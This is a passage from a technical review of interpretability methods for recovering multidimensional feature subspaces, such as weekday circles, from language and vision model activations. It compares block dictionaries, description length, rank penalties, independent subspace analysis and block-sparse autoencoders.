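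Both tests avoid the main ambiguity. Merging two blocks of two atoms would make a block of four, so SAC cannot merge them under a cap of three. With exact codes, it would complete every true block and then stop. Under a cap of four, it would merge the 30 true blocks into 15 blocks of four, because it requires no minimum overlap. Each merged block would be at a distance of about 0.71 from the true blocks inside it, so the recovery rate would be zero even though the fit remained perfect.

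When every signal uses exactly one block, the exhaustive search by Silva and colleagues also works without a cap. They first test all pairs of signals and set aside those that lie on a common line. They then test all triples of the remaining signals for a common plane, and continue with larger sizes. Barring accidental alignments, this finds every block at its true size.

Their practical algorithm instead uses SAC with a cap on block size. When they used it to fill in photographs with half the pixels missing, a cap of eight gave slightly better images (by about 0.25 decibels) than a cap of four. But each image patch used one block, so the higher cap also let a patch use up to eight atoms instead of four. The gain shows that the extra atoms helped, but it doesn't establish that photographs consist of larger blocks.

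### Priors

A cap forbids large blocks outright. A Bayesian prior can instead make them less probable when signals leave much of their space unused. Fel and colleagues describe a prior in which each block is active with probability $\pi$, and the $b$ coefficients of an active block are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. For a given dictionary and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimises

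$$\tfrac12\|x-D\theta\|^2+\lambda\,(\text{number of active blocks}),\qquad \lambda=\sigma^2\log\!\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\mathrm{vol}(B_R)\right),$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(B_R)$ is the volume of the ball.

Fel and colleagues keep $b$ fixed and use this result to justify counting active blocks. The formula is not suitable for comparing different values of $b$, because the volume depends on the units of measurement. Comparing the probability of a signal, summed over all possible coefficients, avoids this problem. Suppose $R$ is ten times $\sigma$ and a signal comes from one true plane. A merged block of four dimensions spreads its probability over a four-dimensional ball, most of which such signals never reach. Given that the block is active, the signal is on average (a geometric mean) about nine times as probable under the true plane as under the merged block, even though the merged block absorbs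 more noise.

Signals that use only one plane are thus evidence for keeping the planes separate. If the two planes always appear together, the comparison favours merging them, since one block then explains both with a single activation. The advantage depends on $R$ and $\sigma$ and disappears if the signals are barely stronger than the noise.

### Description length

One can also count the bits needed to write the data down. For $G$ blocks with $k$ active, Fel and colleagues divide the cost of one activation $x$ into four parts:

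$$L(x)=\log_2\binom{G}{k}+L(\text{coefficients})+L(\text{error})+\frac{1}{N}L(\text{dictionary}).$$

The first part records which blocks are active. The last spreads the cost of the dictionary over the $N$ activations that share it.

This settles the example with 20 true blocks of two atoms. The true blocks, the merged blocks and the single atoms all reproduce the signals perfectly with the same 40 atoms, so only the first two parts differ. The table assumes eight bits per coefficient. For the merged blocks, it also assumes that the signal's two true blocks lie in different merged blocks, as they do in 18 cases out of 19.

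| Units | Bits to name the active units | Bits for coefficients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 single atoms, 4 active | 16.5 | 32 | 48.5 |
| 20 blocks of two, 2 active | 7.6 | 32 | 39.6 |
| 10 blocks of four, 2 active | 5.5 | 64 | 69.5 |

The true blocks give the shortest description. Naming the active atoms one by one takes a longer description than naming the blocks, and merged blocks need coefficients for dimensions that the signal does not use. Comparing description lengths does not require fixing $k$ beforehand, unlike the rule of taking the most blocks for a given $k$.

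Identifying the active units takes more bits in larger dictionaries. With 1,000 blocks of three atoms and 10 blocks active, it takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 bits for identifying 30 single atoms out of 3,000. But blocks save bits only if the features use all the dimensions of their blocks. If the 10 active features are one-dimensional, an unstructured code needs 94 bits to identify 10 atoms out of 3,000, and it stores 10 coefficients instead of 30. At eight bits per coefficient, the total is then 174 bits for single atoms and 318 bits for blocks.

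To apply this to DINOv3, Fel and colleagues first had to decide how much error to allow. They made the activations progressively coarser and checked how well fixed linear classifiers still worked. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected as long as the coarser activations kept about 80% of the variance, but estimating depth required about 90%. They then compared block sizes at these two levels.

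With 20% of the variance left unexplained, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single atoms at every dictionary width and sparsity tested. The best block size was between two and four, and it fell as the dictionary became wider. The best size therefore depends partly on the dictionary, not only on DINOv3.

This comparison gives all blocks the same size, so Fel and colleagues also measured how many of its dimensions each block uses. Their measure, the stable rank, is the sum of a block's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals two for a block that varies equally in two directions and is close to one if a single direction dominates. The average stable rank levelled off near three, even when each block had 16 dimensions.

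The stable rank can be much lower than the number of dimensions that matter. For example, one block from the vision model InceptionV1 represents the orientation of curves as a sum of waves, each of which occupies a plane. The first three planes contain 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Since the first plane has two dimensions, at least one direction in it has 29.5% or more of the variance, so the stable rank is at most about 3.4. Yet the block needs six dimensions to reach 89%. An average stable rank near three is also compatible with a mixture of one-dimensional blocks and much larger ones.

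### Penalties on rank

Dalili and Mahdavi start with blocks that are larger than necessary and let training shrink them. In their autoencoder, each block $j$ has its own encoder matrix $E_j$ and decoder matrix $D_j$. Training adds a penalty proportional to the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the product $D_jE_j$. This penalty pushes weak directions towards zero, which lowers the block's rank.

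They prove that this works in a simple case. Suppose the data contain one feature that fills a sphere of radius $t$ in $d\ge2$ dimensions, the blocks have at least $d$ dimensions, and only one can be active at a time. If the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is positive but below $t^2/d$, every optimal solution uses a single block, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. Using a second block for part of the sphere would add another penalty for the same $d$ directions. However, the penalty also shrinks the reconstruction, multiplying its length by $1-\lambda d/(2t^2)$, so it is a quarter too short when $\lambda$ is half its upper limit.

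On synthetic data with several features, the penalty was partly effective. The effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features fell from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still about three dimensions too many. The effective rank of blocks matched to eight-dimensional features stayed at 7.9.

The penalty does not resolve the choice between merged and separate blocks either. Suppose two features occupy perpendicular planes and every singular value is $w$. The penalty sums the singular values, so it is $4w$ whether the features have separate blocks or share one. Merging also frees a place for another active block, which can lower the error. A low rank is therefore evidence that a block has few dimensions, but it does not show that those dimensions belong to a single feature.

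Making the blocks too small can increase absorption, the extent to which other units represent a concept in place of its main unit. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the block size from six to two in GPT-2, absorption for concept families such as weekdays and colours rose from 23.9% to 43.4%.

### Merging by mutual information

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, decide which subspaces to merge by measuring how strongly they depend on each other. Their method, neighbor distance minimization, divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces. Every activation has a position in each of them, so the method is closer to independent subspace analysis than to sparse coding. It works as follows:

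1. Rotate the activations with an orthogonal matrix and divide the coordinates into small groups of equal size.
2. Within each group, find every activation's nearest neighbour, using only the coordinates in that group.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances smaller.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between groups, which measures how much the position in one reveals about the position in another. Merge two groups if this value, divided by their total number of dimensions, exceeds a threshold.
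5. Continue until no pair exceeds the threshold.

For example, suppose the horizontal plane of a three-dimensional space contains three features, of which at most one is active at a time, and the vertical axis contains two more. Projected onto the horizontal plane, all points lie along three lines, so each has close neighbours. If the method groups the vertical axis with one horizontal axis, the points spread over a plane and the distances between neighbours grow.

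Huang and Hahn also give a looser explanation based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Short distances between neighbours indicate low entropy within the groups. The total correlation,

$$\sum_s H(h^{(s)})-H(h),$$

is the sum of the groups' entropies minus the entropy of the whole activation, and it is zero if the groups are independent. Rotation does not change the second term, so lowering the entropies within the groups makes them less dependent. However, merging two groups also lowers the total correlation, by exactly their mutual information. A single group containing everything would bring it to zero, so the threshold is essential, just as the cap is for SAC.

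Huang and Hahn put 40 features into 12 dimensions in an artificial network. The features formed two groups of 20, with at most one active feature per group. A slightly different version of the method found two six-dimensional subspaces, each depending almost entirely on one group.

For GPT-2, researchers used five cases in which earlier work had found where the model stores a piece of information, such as the previous word. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from a different input and measured how much the model's answer changed. If one subspace holds the information, most of the effect should come from that subspace. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the effect is spread across subspaces. It is close to one if nearly all of the effect comes from one subspace and zero if all subspaces have the same effect.

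| Way of dividing the space | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, better of two versions | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider a value above 0.6 satisfactory. The method's lead over the clusters of SAE features is less clear in individual cases, since the clusters had higher unadjusted scores in two of the five. The table also gives the method's results with its best settings, which probably overstate its performance somewhat.

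A test on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B gives more direct evidence that the subspaces have separate roles. Each prompt made a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then gave the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. About 60% of the time, the model repeated the false answer instead of using what it had learned in training. Disrupting the learned information about the person in one subspace of 256 dimensions made the model repeat the false answer every time. Disrupting the link to the earlier statement in the same subspace had no effect. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only the use of the prompt.

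These subspaces differ in size, but they are large. The method starts with at least 32 dimensions per group and can only merge groups, so it could not isolate the plane that contains the weekdays. Huang and Hahn list this coarseness and the assumption that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular as limitations.

### Training blocks of different sizes together

One could also give a block-sparse featurizer a fixed mixture of block sizes, in the hope that each feature ends up in a block that fits. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried this on synthetic data with 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes such as circles and spirals. When they used 256 three-dimensional blocks, some blocks merged up to three of the straight features. They then replaced the 256 blocks with 128 of one dimension, 38 of two and 90 of three. None of their four training methods sorted the features into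 the right blocks.

The first method kept the blocks with the largest coefficient vectors. Most straight features then ended up in three-dimensional blocks, and the method no longer captured the curved ones properly. A three-dimensional block that contains a line responds to a feature on that line at least as strongly as a one-dimensional block does, and its extra dimensions also pick up parts of other features.

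The second method divided the length of each coefficient vector by the square root of the block's size. This had the opposite effect and favoured one-dimensional blocks too much. Suppose a feature has a coefficient vector of length $a$ in a three-dimensional block. Its adjusted score is $a/\sqrt3$, and the vector's largest coordinate is at least $a/\sqrt3$ in absolute value. So if there is a one-dimensional block along each axis, one of them scores at least as high as the correct block.

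Subtracting a fixed amount per dimension failed similarly, as did a fourth method that replaced the fixed number of active blocks with a learned threshold and a penalty.

According to Jerpelea and Ananthram, the correct assignment would have had a lower loss than blocks of equal size. Training could not reach it because features settle into blocks early, and moving one later raises the loss for a long time before lowering it. Since the right block sizes were also available, the failure was in the search.

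### Letting the number of atoms and the sparsity vary

For single atoms, there is now a uniqueness theorem that does not fix the size of the dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a true dictionary of $M$ atoms reproduces all the data with at most $K$ active atoms and no negative coefficients. They compare it with another dictionary that also reproduces everything, using $m$ atoms with at most $k$ active. If every combination of $K$ true atoms occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients, the two dictionaries are the same up to order whenever one of these conditions holds:

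- $m=M$ and $k=K$.
- $k<K$, whatever the value of $m$.
- $m<M$ and $k<2K$.

For example, suppose the true dictionary has 3,000 atoms with at most 30 active. No other dictionary, however large, can represent the data with at most 29 active atoms. A dictionary with 2,999 atoms must use at least 60 of them for some of the data. These conclusions require sparse combinations of atoms to stay away from linear dependence in both the true dictionary and the alternative, whereas Kong and Lucey's theorem requires this only of the true one.

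The hardest part is showing that a smaller dictionary needs twice as many active atoms. Peng and colleagues link each true atom to the atoms that reproduce it in the other dictionary. By Hall's theorem, each true atom can be matched to its own atom in the other dictionary if every set of true atoms is linked to at least as many atoms there. They show that this condition holds if $k<2K$, first for sets of up to $2K$ atoms and then for larger ones. The other dictionary must then have at least $M$ atoms.

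They also prove a result for dictionaries that are too small to fit the data exactly. If no atom always accompanies another and the sparsity is set suitably, a dictionary with nearly optimal error contains close copies of the most common atoms. Small and large dictionaries should therefore share many atoms. In autoencoders for two text-embedding models, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 directions. The criterion for a match was fairly loose, allowing angles of up to about 46 degrees.

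The theorem does not cover the atoms of a block-structured dictionary, because it assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, and blocks allow only combinations of whole blocks. The theorem would be false if it counted blocks instead of atoms. In the example with 20 blocks of two atoms, merging the blocks in pairs gives 10 blocks with at most two active. The merged dictionary has fewer blocks and no more active blocks, and it still fits perfectly.

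A block version would have to count both active blocks and active dimensions. In the example, the true dictionary uses at most two blocks and four dimensions per signal. Merging blocks uses up to eight dimensions, and treating each atom as its own block uses four blocks, so each alternative is worse on one count and no better on the other. The proof would also need a new way to match blocks of different sizes, because counting dimensions works only when the blocks are the same size.

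The positions within each block would also have to vary enough. A natural requirement is that they do not all lie in a finite number of smaller subspaces. A full circle meets this requirement, but seven separate points do not. The dispute over whether the weekdays form a ring or seven separate states therefore affects what the data can determine when the block size is unknown. If the weekdays are exactly seven points, one atom for each day fits them perfectly, with only one atom active at a time.

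## Can single atoms be learned first and grouped afterwards?

Another approach is to learn single atoms as if there were no blocks, then group them. Unlike the alternation between SAC and BK-SVD, this approach never changes the atoms after grouping them. A theorem guarantees that it works for one class of data.

### When sorting is enough

The theorem concerns independent subspace analysis, in which each independent group of coordinates is called a source. If every source is one-dimensional, the problem becomes independent component analysis (ICA), which has fast algorithms.

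Both methods first rescale the data so that every coordinate has variance one and no two coordinates are correlated. After that, only a rotation is unknown. ICA looks for the rotation that minimizes the sum of the coordinates' entropies, which also makes the coordinates as independent as possible.

Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz (2006), in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, prove that ICA can also find the axes of multidimensional sources, so that only the sorting remains. The theorem requires each source, with coordinates $u_1,\dots,u_d$, to satisfy

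$$H\Big(\sum_i w_iu_i\Big)\ \ge\ \sum_i w_i^2\,H(u_i)\qquad\text{whenever}\quad \sum_i w_i^2=1,$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The left side is the entropy along an arbitrary direction in the source's subspace, and the right side is a weighted average of the entropies along the axes. The condition has to hold for only one choice of perpendicular axes in each subspace, because rotating the axes within a subspace is harmless.

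A source spread evenly around a circle meets the condition. Its projection onto any line through the centre has the same distribution, so both sides are equal. If the radius is $\sqrt2$, each coordinate has variance one and an entropy of about 0.80 (using natural logarithms). With two independent circles of this kind in four dimensions, a coordinate that mixes one axis from each circle in equal parts has an entropy of about 1.32, so ICA does not return it. ICA may return any two perpendicular axes within each plane, but it does not mix axes from different planes.

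A two-dimensional source also qualifies if a quarter turn leaves its distribution unchanged. Twelve equally common months, evenly spaced around a circle and slightly blurred, meet this condition because three months make a quarter turn, but seven weekdays arranged the same way do not. Projecting the seven points onto an axis through one of them gives only four distinct values, because the other six coincide in pairs, while projecting them onto the perpendicular axis gives seven. The directions whose projections have the lowest entropy are therefore never perpendicular to each other.

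### The main step of the proof

Let $s_j$ be the true coordinates and let $y_i=\sum_j W_{ij}s_j$ be the coordinates after some other rotation $W$. Each $y_i$ can contain parts of several sources. The proof bounds its entropy in two steps:

1. Parts from different sources are independent. For independent variables, the entropy power inequality states that $e^{2H(X+Y)}\ge e^{2H(X)}+e^{2H(Y)}$. It follows that the entropy of $y_i$ is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, each rescaled to variance one.
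2. Within a source, the coordinates can depend on each other, so this inequality may fail. The condition on the sources takes its place and bounds the entropy of each part by the entropies of the source's coordinates.

Together, the two steps give

$$H(y_i)\ \ge\ \sum_j W_{ij}^2\,H(s_j).$$

Because $W$ is a rotation, the squared entries in each of its columns add up to one. Summing over $i$ therefore gives $\sum_iH(y_i)\ge\sum_jH(s_j)$, so no rotation gives a smaller sum than the true coordinates.

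This proves that the true coordinates are among the best solutions, but Szabó and colleagues do not rule out other equally good solutions that mix sources. These can occur only with Gaussian distributions, because the inequality in the first step is otherwise strict. ICA therefore separates the sources if none is Gaussian along any direction.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, tested 50 two-dimensional sources shaped like English and Greek letters, which the theorem is not known to cover. With 30,000 samples of the 100-dimensional mixture, the average error was 0.58%, where 0% is perfect separation and 100% is the worst possible result.

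They started with an arbitrary grouping of the coordinates and swapped two coordinates whenever the swap reduced the dependence between groups. The rescaling had already removed ordinary correlation, so they measured dependence using correlations between cosines of the coordinates. The search took between two and six passes through the possible swaps.

### Sorting without known sizes

That search requires knowing the size of each group. In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues (2007) avoid this requirement by measuring the mutual information between every pair of ICA coordinates. They build a network that links the coordinates, with mutual information as the strength of each link. A clustering algorithm then divides the network into groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

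An identity explains why the two stages fit together:

$$I(\text{between groups})=I(\text{all coordinates})-\sum_{\text{groups}}I(\text{within the group}).$$

Here $I$ measures total dependence. ICA minimises the first term on the right, and sorting then makes the second as large as possible.

Póczos and colleagues tested the method on 30,000 samples from ten sources, each with two to five dimensions and 30 in total. They show the recovered sources in pictures but give no error rate. They also applied it to 4,800 images of faces and obtained groups that corresponded mostly to mouths, eyebrows, profiles and eyes. In that test they looked for exactly four groups, so the data alone did not determine the number of groups.

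Pairwise measurements can also miss a group. Suppose two coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random, and a third is their product. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. All three links have strength zero, so they give the clustering no evidence that these coordinates belong in one group. Póczos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but report that pairwise methods often work in practice.

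### Clustering the latents of an autoencoder

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by grouping the latents of ordinary sparse autoencoders. They expected an autoencoder to cover a plane with many atoms, because with only two it would need both for most points, and the sparsity penalty discourages that. Neighbouring atoms in the plane would then point in similar directions. The method takes three steps:

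1. Group the atoms by the cosines of the angles between them.
2. Reconstruct the activations using only the latents in one group.
3. Look for a circle or another irreducible shape in the result, by eye or with a statistical test.

They first tried this on synthetic data in which each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. An autoencoder with 64 latents placed nearly all its active atoms in one plane or the other, and clustering, with the number of groups set to two, recovered both circles almost exactly.

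For GPT-2, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. An automatic score for irreducibility ranked these clusters 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, respectively, so the score narrows the search, but some other clusters rank higher.

The dictionary for Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same algorithm. Engels and colleagues instead linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster, which produced about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found weekdays and months, but no other clear case. They could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or were missed by the clustering.

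The clustered weekday plane can also be used to change the model's answers. Moving activations to another day's position in this plane made Mistral 7B score the new answer an average of 2.01 higher than the original one. With a plane fitted using the weekday labels, the gap was 2.58. Two layers earlier, the clustered plane still gave a gap of 2.32, but with the fitted plane the original answer scored slightly higher.

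Grouping by cosine depends on how densely the atoms cover the plane. Six atoms evenly spaced around a circle are 60 degrees apart, so neighboring atoms have a cosine of 0.5. With five atoms the cosine drops to 0.31, and every link would disappear, leaving the atoms ungrouped. Weekday atoms can be further apart on the circle and still be linked, because they share a common direction that raises their cosines. Two perpendicular atoms are enough to represent the plane, but this method would not group them.

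### Grouping by joint activity

Atoms that are active together need not point in similar directions, so grouping by joint activity could find the perpendicular pair. But it has trouble when atoms densely cover a circle and each responds only to a short stretch of it. Atoms on opposite sides are then never active together, so their overlap, as SAC defines it, is zero. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for atoms that are active together or in smooth succession as the input moves along the shape.

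They also warn that raw overlap favours very common atoms, as it does in SAC, and that separate concepts can occur together without sharing a subspace. For example, a month and a year often appear in the same date, but this does not make them one feature.

Grouping atoms after training also cannot always separate the features. Bhalla and colleagues tested on synthetic data whether a feature can be reconstructed from as many atoms as it has dimensions. Autoencoders with 512 latents did best with about four active. With fewer active, different features shared atoms, so no assignment of each atom to a single group could separate those features.

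Engels and colleagues suggest, but did not test, linking two atoms if either their cosine or their overlap divided by union is high. This would cover both the dense circle and the perpendicular pair, but it would also falsely link atoms whose concepts merely occur together.

### Why the theorem does not carry over

The separation theorem assumes that ICA has exactly as many atoms as the data have dimensions. Each data vector then has only one possible code, and the last step of the proof uses the fact that the squared entries in each column of a rotation matrix sum to one. The autoencoder for Mistral 7B has 16 latents per dimension, so it can use many atoms for one plane, and its atoms need not form a set of axes.

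#### How many atoms a sparse code needs

Dalili and Mahdavi calculate how many atoms a feature requires when few can be active at once. Suppose the feature has $d$ dimensions and its activations have length $t$. Suppose also that they fill at least a small patch of the sphere with that radius, and that at most $k$ atoms, with $k<d$, may represent each one. To bring every activation within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its reconstruction, the dictionary needs at least

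$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ must be small compared with the patch. The proof compares areas. Any $k$ atoms span a subspace with at most $k$ dimensions, and the part of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of it is a thin band. There must be enough bands to cover the patch, and $N$ atoms supply at most $kN^k$ of them.

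For a full circle in a plane with one active atom, we can calculate the exact number of atoms needed. An atom accurately represents the points within an angle of $\arcsin(\varepsilon/t)$ of its line. If coefficients can be negative, each atom covers two opposite arcs of the circle, so the number needed is $\pi/(2\arcsin(\varepsilon/t))$, rounded up. Ordinary autoencoders allow only nonnegative coefficients, so each atom covers one arc and the number doubles before rounding.

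| Largest error allowed | Atoms, any coefficients | Atoms, nonnegative coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 32 |
| 5% | 32 | 63 |
| 1% | 158 | 315 |

If two atoms may be active at once, a dictionary of two atoms is enough for a perfect reconstruction, or three if the coefficients must be nonnegative. In three dimensions, making the error ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 100 with one active atom, but by only about three with two.

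Dalili and Mahdavi observed a similar jump on synthetic data with four features active at a time. With 64 active latents, or 16 per active feature, the autoencoder used about 32 atoms for each 16-dimensional feature. With 32 active latents, it used about 647 atoms for each of these features, and the share of the feature's variance that it reconstructed fell from 93% to 47%. It still used only about 23 atoms for each 12-dimensional feature, although the average had fallen to eight active latents per active feature. The limit on active latents applies to the whole code, so some features can use more than the average.

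When the allowance was large enough, the autoencoders used close to two atoms per dimension for features of every size. We would expect this from perpendicular axes with nonnegative coefficients, since each axis needs one atom for each of its two directions. If the atoms are arranged this way, grouping them by cosine would fail, because no two of them point in similar directions.

#### Why the penalty favours extra atoms

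The covering bound does not apply when two atoms may be active in a plane. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a common training penalty can still reward extra atoms. For an activation $h$ with code $a$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\|h-Da\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|a_j|.$$

The second term, the $\ell_1$ penalty, depends on both the size of the coefficients and how many are nonzero.

Consider points on a circle of radius 1, with $\lambda=0.1$ and perpendicular atoms $v_1$ and $v_2$. The best code for the point halfway between the atoms, (0.707, 0.707), has two coefficients of 0.607. The penalty reduces each coefficient by 0.1, which leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1) and a loss of about 0.131. If (0.707, 0.707) is added as a third atom, a code that uses only this atom has a coefficient of 0.9 and a loss of 0.095, even though the original two atoms already spanned the plane.

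The general proof starts from the same remaining error. If the basis code uses every atom in a $d$-dimensional basis, the error has an entry of $\pm\lambda$ along each one. Suppose a new unit-length atom in the subspace has coordinates $c$ in this basis. When its signs match those of the error, the inner product of the two is $\lambda\|c\|_1$, where $\|c\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. This is larger than $\lambda$ unless the new atom lies along a basis atom, so using the new atom reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. For activations spread evenly over the sphere and $\lambda<t/\sqrt d$, the average loss falls by at least

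$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\big(\|c\|_1-1\big)^2P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the basis code uses every basis atom and the signs match.

For the diagonal atom in the plane, $\|c\|_1=\sqrt2$ and $P$ is about 0.22, so the formula guarantees an improvement of only 0.0002. The actual improvement is much larger, because the best code also reduces the other two coefficients. The average loss falls from 0.118 to about 0.109. Adding more evenly spaced atoms lowers it further, although the gains soon become small:

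| Atoms in the plane, any coefficients | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.096 |
| One for every direction | 0.095 |

In a real autoencoder, these gains compete with the gains from representing other features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, find that covering a curved feature with more latents can slightly reduce the total loss. They warn that an autoencoder may do this instead of learning rarer features.

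If the dictionary's size is fixed, an autoencoder could in principle leave its spare atoms as copies of the basis atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi show that this is unstable under the $\ell_1$ penalty, because turning one copy slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss. Their proof assumes the best possible code for each activation, which a trained encoder may not find.

Many current autoencoders instead keep a fixed number of latents active and do not penalise the size of the coefficients. The $\ell_1$ result does not apply to them, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge. Covering a plane with many atoms can still help, because a point that needs only one atom leaves an active latent available for another feature.

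Published autoencoders contain some of this redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi grouped similar atoms and counted how many dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation within each group of more than three atoms. The median was 1.67 atoms per dimension in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. These ratios are far below those for a finely covered circle, but too high for the atoms to be independent axes.

### A direct comparison with learned blocks

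Jerpelea and Ananthram compared learning blocks from the start with grouping atoms after training, using the same synthetic features as in their test of mixed block sizes. Each of the 300,000 data vectors was the sum of four features in a 128-dimensional space. They trained a block-sparse featurizer with three-dimensional blocks, four of them active at a time, and an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of parameters and 12 active latents.

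They then grouped the autoencoder's atoms by their activity in two ways, using a method called ValuePCA and using partial correlation, which measures how strongly two atoms vary together after accounting for the others. For each true feature, the researchers picked the learned unit whose activity matched it best and calculated $R^2$, the share of the feature's variation that the unit reproduced.

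| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grouped afterwards, ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Grouped afterwards, partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks learned from the start | 0.77 | 0.77 |

When the features were independent, grouping recovered much of what single atoms missed. Atoms that depend on each other then probably belong to the same feature, which is also the reasoning behind the sorting step in independent subspace analysis. In the second dataset, some features often occurred together, so dependence no longer implied a shared feature. ValuePCA lost most of its advantage over single atoms there, while partial correlation lost much less, presumably because it discounts correlations that other atoms can explain.

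Block training scored the same on both datasets. It does not use dependence between atoms to form groups, because the blocks are fixed from the start and training moves their subspaces to reduce the reconstruction error. But the comparison also favoured it, because the number of active blocks equalled the true number of active features and the block size equalled the largest feature dimension. Nobody can supply these numbers with confidence for real activations. Grouping has not solved the problem for real activations either. Jerpelea and Ananthram had earlier tried several grouping methods on autoencoders trained on vision models, with little success.

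## How are blocks learned from the activations of neural networks?

The block-sparse featurizer in that comparison belongs to a family of autoencoders that appeared in 2026 and skip the grouping step. Before training, the researcher divides the latents into blocks of equal size, for example latents 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and so on. During training, each block comes to represent a feature, but no atom moves from one block to another.

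### What fixing the blocks costs

If every true block has the chosen size, fixing the labels loses no generality, because of the renumbering described earlier. If a feature has fewer dimensions than its block, the extra atoms may stay unused or represent part of another feature. A feature with more dimensions than a block needs several blocks, and because the number of active blocks is limited, fewer are left for other features.

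Dalili and Mahdavi saw this competition in synthetic data where every input contained four features and the model could activate only four blocks per input. With eight-dimensional blocks, each 12-dimensional feature took up two blocks, and the model reconstructed 84% of its variation. With 16-dimensional blocks, each feature needed only one block and the model reconstructed 98%, but the number of active coordinates also doubled.

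Fixed blocks can also make the search harder. BK-SVD with a fixed partition consistently failed in tests by Zelnik-Manor and colleagues, because blocks that mixed several features stayed mixed. The same could happen in the new autoencoders, but they usually have far more blocks. For the vision model DINOv3, whose activations have 768 entries, Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks. When one block mixes two features, another block may come to fit one of them better and represent it instead. This could explain why a fixed partition does less harm in these autoencoders, but nobody has tested this directly.

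### Three block-sparse featurizers

Fel and colleagues built three versions that compute the code differently but share a decoder, which sums the contributions of the active blocks to give $\hat x=\sum_jD_j\theta_j$.

The vanilla version has a separate encoder matrix $E_j$ and offset $c_j$ for each block. It computes a candidate code for every block and keeps the $k$ longest:

$$p_j=E_jx+c_j,\qquad \theta_j=\begin{cases}p_j&\text{if }\|p_j\|\text{ is among the }k\text{ largest,}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

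The Grassmannian version, named after the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, requires the atoms of a block to be perpendicular and of unit length. It has no separate encoder and reuses the decoder:

$$p_j=\gamma D_j^\top x,\qquad D_j^\top D_j=I.$$

The number $\gamma$ is learned and shared by all blocks. Selection works as in the vanilla version.

The group lasso version computes $p_j$ with a free encoder but selects blocks by shrinking them:

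$$\theta_j=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\tau_j}{\|p_j\|}\right)p_j.$$

Seghouane and colleagues use the same kind of shrinkage when they update a block, but here each block has its own learned threshold $\tau_j$. Training adds a penalty of $\lambda\sum_j\|\theta_j\|$ to the reconstruction error. The number of active blocks can vary between inputs, so Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only while that number exceeds a target.

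All three versions allow negative coefficients, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder sets to zero. If coefficients had to be nonnegative, a block with two perpendicular atoms could reach only a quarter of its plane, and a feature that runs around a full circle would need more atoms or more blocks. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that allowing negative coefficients mattered for every version.

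Training adjusts all the matrices together by small gradient steps. Several measures keep it stable. In the vanilla version, the size of each decoder matrix has an upper limit. Otherwise the model could double the length of a block's atoms and halve its code, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged but make the block less likely to be selected. In the Grassmannian version, the atoms drift away from perpendicular, and a correction every 20 steps is enough to restore them. All three versions also train the blocks that narrowly missed selection to reconstruct whatever the selected blocks left out, because a block that is never selected would otherwise never improve.

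The choice of version affects conclusions about the features. On DINOv3 activations, with 16 dimensions available per block, the vanilla and Grassmannian blocks used about ten dimensions on average, by an entropy-based measure, while the group lasso blocks used about three. All three versions were trained on the same activations, so at least part of this difference comes from the method.

### Why the penalty counts blocks

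The rule of limiting the number of active blocks follows from the prior described earlier, in which a block is inactive with probability $1-\pi$ and otherwise has coefficients spread evenly over a ball. Let $V$ be the ball's volume, and let the noise be Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the most probable code for an activation $x$ minimises

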